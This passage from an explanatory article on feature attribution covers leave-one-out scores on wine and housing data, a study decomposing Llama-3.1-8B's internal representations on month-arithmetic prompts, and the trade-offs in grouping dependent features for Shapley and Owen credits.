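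They applied the method to leave-one-out scores, the measure that Bailey and colleagues used for house prices. In data on 6,496 wines, density and residual sugar have the highest scores for predicting quality. Sugar has little predictive power alone. It raises density, but the two have opposite effects on quality, so each becomes informative only when the other is known. Citric acid is one of the best single predictors, but its leave-one-out score is close to zero because other features, especially volatile acidity, contain the same information.

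In data on house prices in 20,433 Californian districts, longitude and latitude have the highest scores, mostly because of interactions, since neither is very informative about location without the other. Income and distance to the ocean score low, although each predicts prices well on its own.

The method needs only three extra model fits, whatever the size of the groups, but it compares only two groups at a time. The interaction it measures also depends on the population, and is nearly zero for the product of two strongly correlated normal features. A small interaction therefore does not show that a model is additive in the two groups.

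### Prompt factors in a language model

A researcher who can choose the inputs can instead make the factors independent. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. Each of their prompts gives the start and end dates of an event, such as January 13 and March 13, then breaks off partway through a second interval of the same length. If the second interval starts on May 13, the next word should be July. The factors are the three months in the prompt, A, B and C, and everything else in it stays fixed.

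The function being decomposed is the internal representation of the last word, a list of thousands of numbers, at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The decomposition works as it does for a function that outputs a single number, except that the average squared length of a term replaces its variance.

The design makes the factors independent because the prompts cover every combination of the twelve values of each month, and each of the 1,728 prompts has equal weight. The Efron–Stein terms are therefore exactly orthogonal, and the study includes a proof. The researchers repeated the whole grid with ten random choices of name, event and date.

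The main results, however, leave out prompts in which two months are the same, because the interaction terms are much larger there and would dominate the averages. In the remaining 1,320 prompts, the months are like draws without replacement from twelve, and any function of A has a correlation of −1/11 with the same function of B. Arora and colleagues still calculate the terms from the full grid, but these terms are only nearly orthogonal on the reduced set. The dependence is weak, and they repeat the analyses with all the prompts in their appendices.

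They found that in the middle layers, the interaction between A and B depends mainly on B − A, the length of the interval. From about layer 18, the three-way interaction depends mainly on C + B − A, which is the answer. To test whether the model uses these terms, they subtracted one of them from the representation at a single layer and let the model continue. The unmodified model has the right answer among its three most likely next words in 85 percent of cases. Removing the A–B term at layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced this figure, as did removing the three-way term at about layer 18 or later.

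The interactions between B and C and between C and A also followed the differences between months, but removing them hardly affected the answers, so a term can have a clear structure and still matter little to the result. The model answered better than the unmodified version when its later layers kept only the mean and the three-way term, so some of the other terms seem to interfere with the task.

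The independence holds for these prompts but not for ordinary text, where meetings that last two months are probably more common than meetings that last eleven. Even so, every combination of months is a sensible prompt, so averaging over all of them does not require impossible cases, as it can with tables of houses. However, each additional month multiplies the number of prompts by twelve.

### Choosing the groups

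Someone working with existing records cannot redesign the inputs, so they have to choose how to group the features. In their workshop paper, Jullum and colleagues prefer to group features by meaning, because a reader can understand a credit for "track record" but may learn nothing from a credit for a statistical cluster. Miroshnikov and colleagues group dependent features together because the credits are then the same whether they use conditional or marginal means. The two aims conflict when features with different meanings are strongly dependent, such as a borrower's income and postcode.

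When an explanation is for a customer or a doctor, it is usually better to start by grouping features by meaning. One can then check how well each group predicts the others and merge those that overlap most. Groups that remain dependent cause the same problems as dependent features. Conditional credits include what one group reveals about another, marginal credits rely on combinations that may not occur, and the variances of the terms no longer add up to the total variance. Jullum and colleagues note in their technical report that there is no gold standard for grouping and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings can help.

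A group's credit does not show how each feature in the group contributed. In the example with f = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_3, group A gets a credit of zero when x_1 = 1, x_2 = −1 and x_3 = 0, although its two features push the output strongly in opposite directions. This can also matter legally. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who work for an American lender, point out that a lender who declines an application must send a notice explaining which attributes of the model contributed to the decision. An applicant would learn very little from a notice that named only a group called "personal information".

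One remedy is to keep the features of interest separate and group only the rest. Another is to divide a group's credit among its members with Owen values. This takes much less computation than Shapley values for all features, since it uses only sets made of whole groups plus part of one group. But the division inside a group of dependent features again depends on whether conditional or marginal means are used, a choice that grouping was meant to avoid.
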